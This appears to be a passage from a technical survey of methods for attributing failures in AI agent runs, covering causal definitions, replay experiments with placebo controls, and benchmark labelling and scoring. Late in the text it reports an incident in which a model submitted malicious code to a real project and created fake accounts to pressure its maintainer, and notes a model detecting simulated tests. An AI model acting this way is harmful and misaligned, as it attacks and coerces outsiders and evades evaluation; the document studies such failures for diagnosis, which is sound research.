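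Any definition that requires a single decisive correction, including the one from Who&When, fails on the first row. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible definition. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys it and its uses in checking software. In one version, an event is a cause if changing it together with some set of other changes removes the failure, but those other changes alone do not. Correcting the limit to 30 leaves the payment in place, and correcting the age as well removes it, so the wrong age is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the wrong limit.

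Wang and colleagues' method distinguishes the two rows by identifying the pair of errors as the smallest culprit in the first and each error alone as a culprit in the second. The method can be slow because it may have to test every combination of faulty components. Four violations have 15 combinations, but 37 violations, the average in Aksoy's software-repair runs, have about 137 billion. The constraint graph can shorten the search because only the violations above R3 are candidates.

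Datta and colleagues describe a case between the two rows. A user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and trusts the majority. All three wrongly vouch for an attacker's key, although two would have been enough. The user needs an answer from the third notary to continue, but the content of that answer makes no difference. Datta and colleagues call the third notary a progress enabler and remove it from the cause. Any of the three notaries can be the progress enabler, so their analysis gives three separate causes, each with a different pair of notaries. A constraint graph would have three roots and would not show that one of them was unnecessary.

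### When every step passes

Some failures have no faulty step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which each step satisfies its own rule but the whole run breaks a policy. In the simplest of its constructed examples, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and up to $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

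If the shop has written the daily limit as a constraint, a program finds the violation at the third purchase. No violation lies above it in the graph, so the third purchase becomes the root. That is misleading, because the purchases are interchangeable and the third broke the limit only because it came last. Leaving out any one of them would have brought the total down to $180. The repair is to add a running total, which the system lacked.

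In another example, an insurer requires a manager to review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the check passes and the account goes to automatic quoting. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but nobody repeats the check. The rule exists, but a program applies it too early, so the repair is to apply it again to the final figure.

The other two kinds are harder to detect because the evidence changes along the way. In the first, an insurer might send any case with three or more serious exceptions to a senior reviewer. A case starts with four, but one step corrects an address, another removes a duplicate, and a third judges a discrepancy immaterial, so only one exception is left at the final check. Each decision is defensible, and which one takes the count below three depends only on the order of the steps. In the second, a series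 of accurate summaries may each drop a few details until the reviewer receives only one of the five facts that mattered. For both kinds, Kurady and colleagues recommend checking the original evidence instead of the processed version, which is possible only if the system kept it. Even then, a program can recount exceptions, but deciding whether a discrepancy is material still takes judgement.

The constraint graph of such a run looks like the graph of the refund run without R2, because both have a violation near the end with nothing above it. An investigator can tell the two runs apart by checking the values that the last action used, since one of them is false in the refund run and all of them are true in the purchasing run.

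### When the arrows are uncertain

The arrow from R2 to R3 depends on whether the agent used its note when it paid, and we can't tell that from the log. A program could give the arrow a probability instead of treating it as certain. If that probability is 0.7 and the verdicts are certain, the root of R3 is step 4 with probability 0.7 and step 6 with probability 0.3.

The calculation is harder when there are several paths. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) solves a similar problem with Datalog, a language in which if-then rules derive new facts from known ones. The method is meant to stop an agent before it breaks a policy, not to diagnose a failure. It turns a trace into a derivation graph, which shows how each fact follows from others, and calculates how likely the final fact could be.

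In their example, an agent removes private data from one file, combines the result with a second file and is about to send it to an outsider. The first file contains private data with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file contains private data with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

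But they may not be independent. The removal tool might fail only on files that contain private data, and the second file might contain private data only when the first causes no leak. The probability of a leak could then be as high as 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A system that blocked actions with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would allow this one if it assumed independence.

The same calculation works for the arrows in a constraint graph. R2 leads to R4 if the email used the note directly, or if the payment used the note and the email used the payment. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for the email using the note, 0.7 for the payment using the note and 0.9 for the email using the payment. Assuming independence gives

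0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.815.

Without that assumption, the answer could be anything from 0.6 to 1. Independence is doubtful here, because a model that overestimates how much the agent relied on its notes would probably do so for both the payment and the email.

An exact calculation of this kind grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates the highest possible risk. Overestimating is the right kind of error for blocking dangerous actions, but a diagnosis would also need a lower limit to show how weak the link between two violations might be.

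The probabilities are the weakest part. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest estimating a tool's failure rate by testing it on cases with known answers. Few such answers exist for arrows between an agent's errors, and the experts and models in Yang and colleagues' test mostly disagreed about these arrows. A program can combine the probabilities consistently, but the 0.7 for the arrow from R2 to R3 would still be somebody's estimate.

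## Testing the suspected step by replay

An experiment can show whether the agent relied on its false note when it paid, which the log of the refund run doesn't show. Someone restores the run to the moment before step 4, replaces "delivered 15 days ago" with "delivered 45 days ago", and lets the same agent continue. If the agent now asks for approval, the note probably affected its decision to pay.

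The test compares success rates over several continuations, because the agent may act differently each time. It also needs a control, because an agent that gets a second chance sometimes succeeds without any correction.

### A correction and its placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this test into a score. An intervention is a pair (t, a′), where t is a step and a′ is the action that replaces the agent's own action a_t. A program restores the state before step t and carries out a′, and the same agent then continues k times. Let Y_j = 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. The control, or placebo, restores the same state but carries out the original action a_t. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

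ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t).

Canale and Soulis use k = 5 and give the result in percentage points. Suppose two corrections to the refund run produced the following results, where success means the agent doesn't violate R3.

| Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes after the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: the note gives 45 days | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +80 |
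| Step 2: the agent verifies the customer's identity | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

The placebo at step 4 puts the false note back, and the agent pays without approval every time. The placebo at step 2 leaves out the identity check, but the agent then redoes every later step, including writing the note, and reads the date correctly in three of five continuations. It also does so in three of five when the identity check is included, so the check makes no difference. Without the placebo, that 60% success rate would make the skipped check look like a cause of the unapproved payment.

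Five continuations on each side give only a rough estimate for a single run. If a correction had no effect, four successes out of ten would all fall on the corrected side about 2% of the time, so the +80 is unlikely to be luck. The score of zero is less certain, because if the true success rate were 60% on both sides, the score would have a standard deviation of 31 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take 48 continuations on each side.

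If the agent had paid only because the customer had confirmed, the score for correcting the note would be close to zero, even though the log would be the same.

### Redrawing a step instead of correcting it

Correcting a step requires knowing what the agent should have done. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this knowledge. It treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on everything before it and on chance, and allows five kinds of intervention.

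| Intervention | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action from the same agent | The agent writes its note at step 4 again |
| Force an action | The note at step 4 says 45 days |
| Replace a tool result | The order lookup at step 2 returns 15 days |
| Edit the history | The customer's confirmation disappears before step 6 |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step 4 |

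Shah's basic estimator tests each step by redrawing its action. It keeps all earlier actions, lets the agent choose that one action again, runs forward many times and measures how much the failure rate changes.

Suppose the refund agent misreads the date 40% of the time and always pays after writing a false note. Redrawing step 2, 3 or 4 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 40%, because in each case the agent writes the note again. We therefore can't tell from the size of the effect which of these steps matters. Redrawing step 6 leaves the failure rate at 100%, because the agent has already written the false note.

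Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the point of commitment, the last step where deciding again could still prevent the failure. In the refund run, it is step 4.

The rule's answer can depend on the number of continuations. If the agent reopened the order before paying in 5% of continuations, a large enough test would detect this small effect at step 6, and the point of commitment would move there. The method would also find no cause if the agent misread the date every time, because redrawing the note would never help. Forcing the correct note would still reveal the cause.

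Redrawing one step at a time also gives misleading numbers when two mistakes cause a failure only together. Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step run that fails only if two of the steps, A and B, both go wrong. Judging from the published figures, a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Redrawing A, the earlier step, also redraws B, so the failure rate drops from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only B leaves A wrong, so the failure rate drops to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although a failure rate can't fall by more than 1.

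For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent redraws the others. Here

v(∅) = 0.09, v({A}) = v({B}) = 0.3, v({A, B}) = 1.

Keeping A's mistake raises the probability of failure by 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 if the agent redraws B, and by 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 if B keeps its mistake too. A's share is the average of the two:

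(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455.

B gets the same share as A, and the two shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between the original run and a completely redrawn one. Shah's program estimated the shares from samples as 0.44 for A, 0.45 for B and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

An equal split doesn't show whether the failure needed both mistakes. If either one had been enough, the shares would also be equal, at about 0.25 each. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the program has to sample them. Shah has checked both estimators only on synthetic runs with known answers.

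### How often a model finds a repair

In October 2026, Canale and Soulis used their score to compare how well models diagnose failures. The failed agents, all small models, worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where a program could restore any earlier state and check the final refunds, emails and stock levels. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent repeated it in at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most once in five tries when restarted at its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, in runs that averaged 66 steps.

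Each of 13 models read every failed run, along with the agent's task and tools. The model was told that the run had failed but not why, and had to name one step and one replacement action. The program discarded free-text reasons and shortened other text, so the model couldn't pass advice to the agent.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The comparison was also unequal because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

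When Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have received credit for these successes.

One 44-step run shows why the placebo must match the step. The only fault in the outcome was a missing or incomplete email to a customer owed compensation for late deliveries.

| Replacement | Models that chose it | Successes after the replacement | Successes after the placebo | Score |
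|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a better email, worded differently | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The placebo at step 42 did better than the one at step 43 because it made the agent rewrite the email, and the new email was often better. The refunds in the original run were right, so the change at step 42 introduced a new mistake.

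### Explaining a failure and preventing it

In another test, Canale and Soulis had models supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. The 62 runs that would fail were mixed with 25 that would succeed, and the supervisor wasn't told which were which.

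GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed failures well after the fact, scoring +45.2, but was the weakest of the five live supervisors, scoring +30.6 on the same failures. It was the only one of the four models tested in both roles to show a significant difference between the two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, scored +43.5 as a supervisor.

A possible reason is that GPT-6.1 Sol often left the important decision to the agent, which could then repeat its mistake. In 81% of its interventions, it made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the failures, it intervened before the step that it later named in its own diagnosis. In the refund run, making the agent reopen the order wouldn't help if it misread the date again.

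This comparison rests on one model and one simulated business, so it doesn't show how general the problem is. But choosing a supervisor by how well it diagnosed finished runs would have favoured GPT-6.1 Sol over some models that prevented more failures.

### Testing diagnoses with edits and reruns

Ma and colleagues reran the Who&When experiments for DoVer, a system that uses replay to test a judge's diagnosis. DoVer splits a run wherever the agents make a new plan and asks a model to suggest a faulty step in each part. The model then rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent, and DoVer resumes the run from that point three times.

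A diagnosis is validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It is refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. It is partly validated if they follow the edit and make progress but succeed in fewer than two reruns. Most other cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't follow the edit.

| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
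|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web research | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, general assistance | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| General assistance, easiest level | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| School mathematics | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

One refuted diagnosis was that a web agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

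Ma and colleagues didn't subtract a placebo success rate from their results, so some of the reruns may have succeeded by chance. In ReplayRCA, agents had a 27.7% success rate without any correction. The tasks were different, but this shows that the effect of chance can be large. As a partial control, Ma and colleagues gave the agents feedback on their final answers without going back to an earlier step. This repaired none of 26 failures, which suggests that going back to an earlier step helps, but doesn't show that DoVer chose the right step.

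*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests individual steps instead of starting from a judge's diagnosis. A model proposes three replacements for each candidate step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. The system gives priority to the replacement that changes the least text.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, across mathematics, coding, web research and medical research. But it executed the altered runs only for the coding tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other three kinds of task, a model predicted the outcome. On coding, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with CausalFlow's 41.2%, but made larger edits.

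Counting only the best of three reruns can also make a correction look effective by luck when the later steps vary at random. If an agent succeeded in 20% of reruns without any correction, at least one of three reruns would succeed 49% of the time.

On school mathematics problems, the overall benefit was smaller than one would expect from the repair rate. CausalFlow requires agents to write their steps in a fixed structure, and agents working this way solved 75.0% of the problems. Repairs raised this to 88.1%, the same score the model got when it answered directly, without the structure or repairs.

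### A repair point need not be the cause

The step with the highest score may come after the original mistake, because the score measures how much a replacement helps. Suppose we replace the payment at step 6 of the refund run with a request for approval, and all five continuations succeed. The placebo runs still include the unapproved payment, so they all fail. The score is +100, higher than the +80 for correcting the note, even though the agent paid because of the note.

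In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and they count a repair at either step as correct. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could repair the same failure.

Choosing the earliest repair point doesn't solve the problem either, because a helpful action can prevent a failure even where nothing has gone wrong yet. At step 3, the agent opens the refund policy, which is reasonable. If we made it reopen the order there instead, it might read the date more carefully and succeed five times out of five, compared with three out of five for the placebo. Step 3 would then score +40 even though it contains no mistake.

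The Who&When definition avoids this by considering only mistakes. Replay alone can't identify mistakes, but constraints can identify some of them. In the refund run, correcting the violations at steps 2, 4 and 6 gives scores of 0, +80 and +100, so step 4 has the earliest violation whose correction helps.

Replay can also correct the constraint graph. If the customer were an impostor, an identity check at step 2 would fail, and an agent that followed the rules would stop there. All five continuations would then avoid the unapproved payment, compared with three of five with the placebo. The score of +40 would show that skipping the check mattered. The graph doesn't show this because no later step used the check's result.

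### Whether the restored run is really the same

Replay assumes that the restored state matches the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption on 24 states from a set of agent tasks in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that no language model could introduce variation.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots into processes that started with the same random seed. The continuations differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out only the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so a restored run could have a tool failure where the live run had none. Once they also restored that position, all 24 states matched the live run.

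Two common checks would have missed the problem. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, even when they differed from the live run. The final grades never differed either, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unaltered reference run. They found none in earlier work on replay, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. However, before each intervention, ReplayRCA repeats the recorded actions and confirms that every tool result is the same, character for character.

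Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email, music and payments. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model. The results depended on how they controlled randomness and what they compared.

| What had to match | Original settings | Random numbers reset before each interaction |
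|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens that differed between runs. These differences might be harmless in recorded code, but a live agent reads the printed text and could react to them.

Passing every check in the table didn't guarantee that two restored runs would behave the same way afterwards. Liu and Lu took one run that passed under both settings and added a request to reset a password. The call and its reply were the same in both versions, but the databases then differed because the hidden random state was different. In another test on the same run, one restored version accepted a change to a playlist and the other refused it, because the two versions differed in which login tokens were still valid. An intervention also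 adds a new action, so it can expose differences that the original actions did not reveal.

If the correction and the placebo both start from copies of the same restored state, the comparison can still be fair. But the replayed run then differs slightly from the original, so the result may not explain the original failure.

The model is another source of variation. Shah points out that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, because the computation depends on which other requests the provider processes at the same time. In Shah's tests, a local model with a fixed seed reproduced its output exactly. With a hosted model, an investigator can't expect to reproduce each continuation word for word and has to compare success rates instead.

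### Cost and actions that cannot be undone

Testing one suspected step with five corrections and five placebos takes ten continuations. Testing every step of a 66-step run takes 660, or about 22,000 agent steps if each continuation covers half the run on average. An investigator therefore needs a judge or a constraint graph to narrow down the steps first. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents partly because replay takes so much computation, and they estimate that a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much per intervention.

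Replay needs more than an ordinary log. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the published Who&When logs because they contain only the agents' messages, so they ran the tasks again and saved the state at every step. Adding state saving to two existing agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

Some actions also can't be repeated safely. Replaying the refund run in the shop's real systems could pay the customer ten more times and send ten more emails. Restoring the shop's database afterwards wouldn't retrieve the money or unsend the emails. Shah's method leaves out tools with real effects, and ReplayRCA runs entirely in a simulation. To replay the refund run safely, the shop would need a separate copy of its systems with a fake payment service.

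The copy would also have to respond to actions that the original agent never took. If the corrected agent asks the customer for a photograph of the kettle, the log contains no reply. Somebody has to write one or have a model play the customer, and the result may depend on the invented reply.

### Replaying a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the people it targeted as simulated in its reasoning, so one possible explanation was that it attacked because it lacked the information that they were real.

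Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the code and gave it a summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, as such systems often do when a run becomes too long. They used up to 16 edits to vary the summary on one point, whether the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another model without internet access simulated the tool results.

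With about four of the edits, the model began to answer more often than not, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But its attack rate stayed the same, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. Missing information about the maintainer therefore doesn't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it complete the task, though they describe their evidence for the underlying cause as indirect.

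They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. This is a repair point in the same sense as step 6 of the refund run. The instruction prevented most of the attacks, but its success doesn't show why the model attacked without it.

The replay was also less exact than one in ReplayRCA, because it started from a summary and used invented tool results. A model that detects this may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it too often suspected that it was in a simulation. In separate simulated tests, its output stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated.

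## How diagnostic methods are scored, and what the scores hide

Replay tests a diagnosis directly, but it requires too many resources for most comparisons between methods. Researchers usually compare each answer with a label, the step someone has already judged to be the cause of the failure, and count the matches. The score therefore depends on the labels and the matching rule as well as the method.

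### Where the labels come from

People can read a failed run and mark the step that caused the failure, as in Who&When and AgentRx. A program can also plant an error in a successful run and use the error's position as the label, as in AgentTrace's synthetic runs. Natural failures are the kind developers have to repair, but their labels depend on the annotators' judgement. The position of a planted error is certain, but the error may not resemble those agents make by themselves.

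*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, created by planting errors in successful ones. The runs come from 26 sets of tasks and include text, images and video. A program replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that causes a particular kind of error at that step. The agent continues from there, and the dataset includes the run only if it now fails.

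This filter removes errors that the agent recovers from, but it can also keep harmless changes. An agent that succeeds in 80% of continuations from a given point will fail in 20% of them even if the planted change has no effect. A placebo, in which the agent continues without the added instruction, would show how often that happens.

*RecordRoute* (2026), a trained system, has the highest score so far on the text runs, 82.0%, measured on sets of tasks left out of its training. Deng and colleagues got 64% to 72% from the prompted models described earlier.

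Planted errors aren't always easy to find, though. In *VERSE* (2026), a model examined 1,354 runs with one planted fault each and named the exact step in only 36.9%. It listed the right class of fault in 98.7%, but it gave 2.9 guesses per run on average, and its first guess was right in 62.0%.

### Exact matches and near misses

Suppose a method diagnoses N runs. Let e_i be the labelled step in run i and ê_i the step that the method names. Step accuracy counts only the runs in which ê_i = e_i. With a tolerance of k steps, the score becomes

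Acc_k = (number of runs with |ê_i − e_i| ≤ k) / N.

*SIRCA* uses k = 1, and Deng and colleagues also use k = 3. Agent accuracy is more lenient than step accuracy. In the refund run, six of the eight steps belong to the agent, so naming any of them would count as correct for agent accuracy. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two scores don't always move together.

The label for the unapproved refund is step 4 under the Who&When definition and step 6 under the TraceElephant definition. The table shows which answers score a point against each label.

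| Step named | Label 4, exact | Label 4, within one step | Label 6, exact | Label 6, within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: skips the identity check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: opens the policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: misstates the delivery age | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: customer confirms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6: pays without approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7: sends the false email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A method that correctly traces the payment to the misreading scores zero against a TraceElephant label, even when answers within one step of the label count as correct. With that tolerance, a method that identifies the customer's confirmation as the cause scores a point against both labels, although nothing went wrong at that step.

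A fixed tolerance also makes a correct score much easier to get in short runs. A tolerance of one step accepts three answers, which is 38% of the steps in an eight-step run but under 5% in a 66-step run. In the refund run, with k = 3 and step 4 as the label, every answer except step 8 would count as correct.

Tolerance is still useful for detecting differences in numbering. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports a large gap between exact accuracy and accuracy within one step. This may be because some models pick the observation where an error becomes visible, while the label marks the decision that produced it. Exact scoring would then mark those models wrong for using a different labelling convention, even though they found the error.

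An answer can differ from the label without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to each of 88 Who&When failures, while the labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Their answers would score only 45% under exact matching. But a deviation before the labelled step is compatible with both definitions, so they count only the 11 deviations that come after it as real disagreements. This rule would be useless for scoring a method, because a method that always named step 1 would never be marked wrong.

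### How far annotators agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* presents MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs in which three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two experts marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. The experts had different ideas of how a task should have gone. For example, one expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would accept either order.

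AgentRx looks very different, with a reported agreement of κ = 0.89. Kappa, written κ, measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If two people each chose one step of an eight-step run at random, they would agree 12.5% of the time. If they actually agreed 90% of the time, κ would be (0.90 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.89. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

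The MP-Bench percentages aren't values of κ, and they leave out all the steps that nobody marked, on which the experts agreed. Including those steps would not close the gap, however. Let m be the share of all steps that at least one expert marked. From the three percentages, two experts disagree about 56% of these steps on average, and each expert marks about 53% of them. The version of κ for several annotators is then

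κ = 1 − 0.56m / [2 × 0.53m × (1 − 0.53m)] ≈ 1 − 0.52 / (1 − 0.53m).

This is largest when m is close to zero, and even then it is only about 0.48.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what the annotators were asked to do. AgentRx's annotators followed a common procedure and chose one critical failure per run. The MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and the researchers deliberately didn't show them what a correct run would look like. People can apply one definition consistently, as they did for AgentRx, but they differ more when they have to supply their own, as they did for MP-Bench. High agreement doesn't show that the chosen step caused the failure, because annotators who follow the same rule can all make the same mistake.

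MP-Bench scores a ranking of steps instead of a single answer. The more experts marked a step, the higher it should come. In the simpler version of the score, g_r is the share of experts who marked the step that the method puts in place r, and

DCG = Σ g_r / log₂(r + 1).

Dividing a method's DCG by the DCG of the ideal ranking gives a score between 0 and 1, called nDCG. Suppose all three experts marked step 4 of the refund run, two marked step 6 and one marked step 2. The ideal ranking is 4, 6, 2. A method that ranked them 6, 4, 2 would score 0.92, and a method that named only step 6 would score 0.42. Under exact matching with step 4 as the label, both would score zero.

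To produce a ranking, the researchers asked each model three times and counted how often it named each step. On a version of the score that gives more weight to steps the experts agreed on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The experiment shows that models find many of the steps that experts consider faulty. The researchers conclude that models had looked weak on Who&When because it gives each run a single label. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because its runs, models and metric all differ from those in the original Who&When tests.

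### Doubtful labels in Who&When

Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When labels while developing DoVer and considered 14 uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these runs, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In one, they tried to find a web page first by scrolling and then by using a calendar, and the two attempts went wrong for different reasons. In five runs, two agents shared the blame. For example, a coordinating agent told a web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

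The uncertain labels affected the comparison between models:

| Model | Step accuracy, 15 certain labels | Step accuracy, 14 uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

GPT-5 was better on the certain labels and much worse on the uncertain ones, so a score over all 29 runs would hide its advantage. The samples are small, though, and Ma and colleagues found the problem by comparing the models' answers with the labels. This draws attention to labels that the models' answers didn't match, which could exaggerate the difference between the two columns.

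In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelled mistakes had caused failures. They restarted failed coding runs from intermediate steps and estimated the probability of success from each one. If a labelled mistake caused the failure, this probability should be lower after it than before. They asked four leading models to find the first mistake, and for 66% of the models' labels the probability did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step.

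A label can be right even if the probability of success doesn't drop. If the task was too hard for the agent from the start, that probability would be near zero throughout, and no mistake could lower it much. But judges from different model families also disagreed, choosing the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, so one judge's answer would often have been wrong if scored against another's label.

### What gives a planted error away

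Planting an error avoids disputes about where it is, but can leave clues that reveal its position. In an October 2026 audit, Xu and Gao looked for such clues in *Who&When Pro* and for different weaknesses in two other collections.

Two of the text systems in *Who&When Pro* record the agent's reasoning. As described earlier, a classifier that reads this reasoning one step at a time finds nearly every planted error in them. One of the two, ALFAgent, carries out household tasks in a text game. In one run, it has to put a cellphone in a desk, and at the planted step it reasons that a CD is similar enough to use instead. This is clearly wrong even without the rest of the trace. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the classifier recognises mistakes of this kind or signs of the instruction that produced them. In either case, it can find the labelled step without comparing it with any other, so a high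 score doesn't show that a judge can compare steps.

ALFAgent is also the system in which the reasoning stops after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error in 99.7% of runs, while GPT-4.1 finds it in 58.8%. Prompted judges did worse where the planted text was most explicit. GPT-4.1 found only 8 of the 53 errors that the agent's reasoning described as a loop, but 175 of the other 257 errors with reasoning at the planted step.

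The second collection, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural failures. Its test set has 163 failed runs, and a method has to identify the first faulty turn as the run unfolds. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | All 163 | 55 natural failures | 108 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
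| Classifier on a model's activations | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |

The one-turn classifier and GPT-4.1 tie only because of the mixture. The classifier leads by 17.6 points on planted errors and trails by 34.5 on natural failures. If w is the share of planted errors, the two are level when

17.6w = 34.5(1 − w), or w = 0.66,

which is almost exactly their share in the test set. The top place also depends on the mixture. The classifier on activations leads DeepSeek V4 Pro only while more than 63% of the errors are planted. Somebody who cared about natural failures would choose one of the language models.

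The kind of task may explain part of this contrast, because all the coding failures in the test set are planted and most of the natural failures come from agentic tasks. When Xu and Gao compared planted and natural failures on agentic tasks alone, the gaps shrank and were no longer statistically clear. In a larger sample of agentic failures, the words in a turn still helped a classifier find planted errors but not natural ones.

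Aegis, the third collection, asks which agents in a conversation were at fault, and there may be several. Its weakness is the metric, micro-F1. Precision P is the share of accused agents that were at fault, recall R is the share of faulty agents that the method accused, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The "micro" version computes P and R over all conversations together. Accusing everybody raises recall enough to make up for the false accusations:

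| Method | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse every agent | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 20.7% |

Accusing every agent doesn't help a developer find which ones were at fault. It misses some faulty agents only because their names in the labels don't match the names in the conversations. Correcting differences in capitals and spaces gives GPT-4.1 a small lead on micro-F1, but its lead on exact sets is still more than four times as large.

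### Always naming the last step

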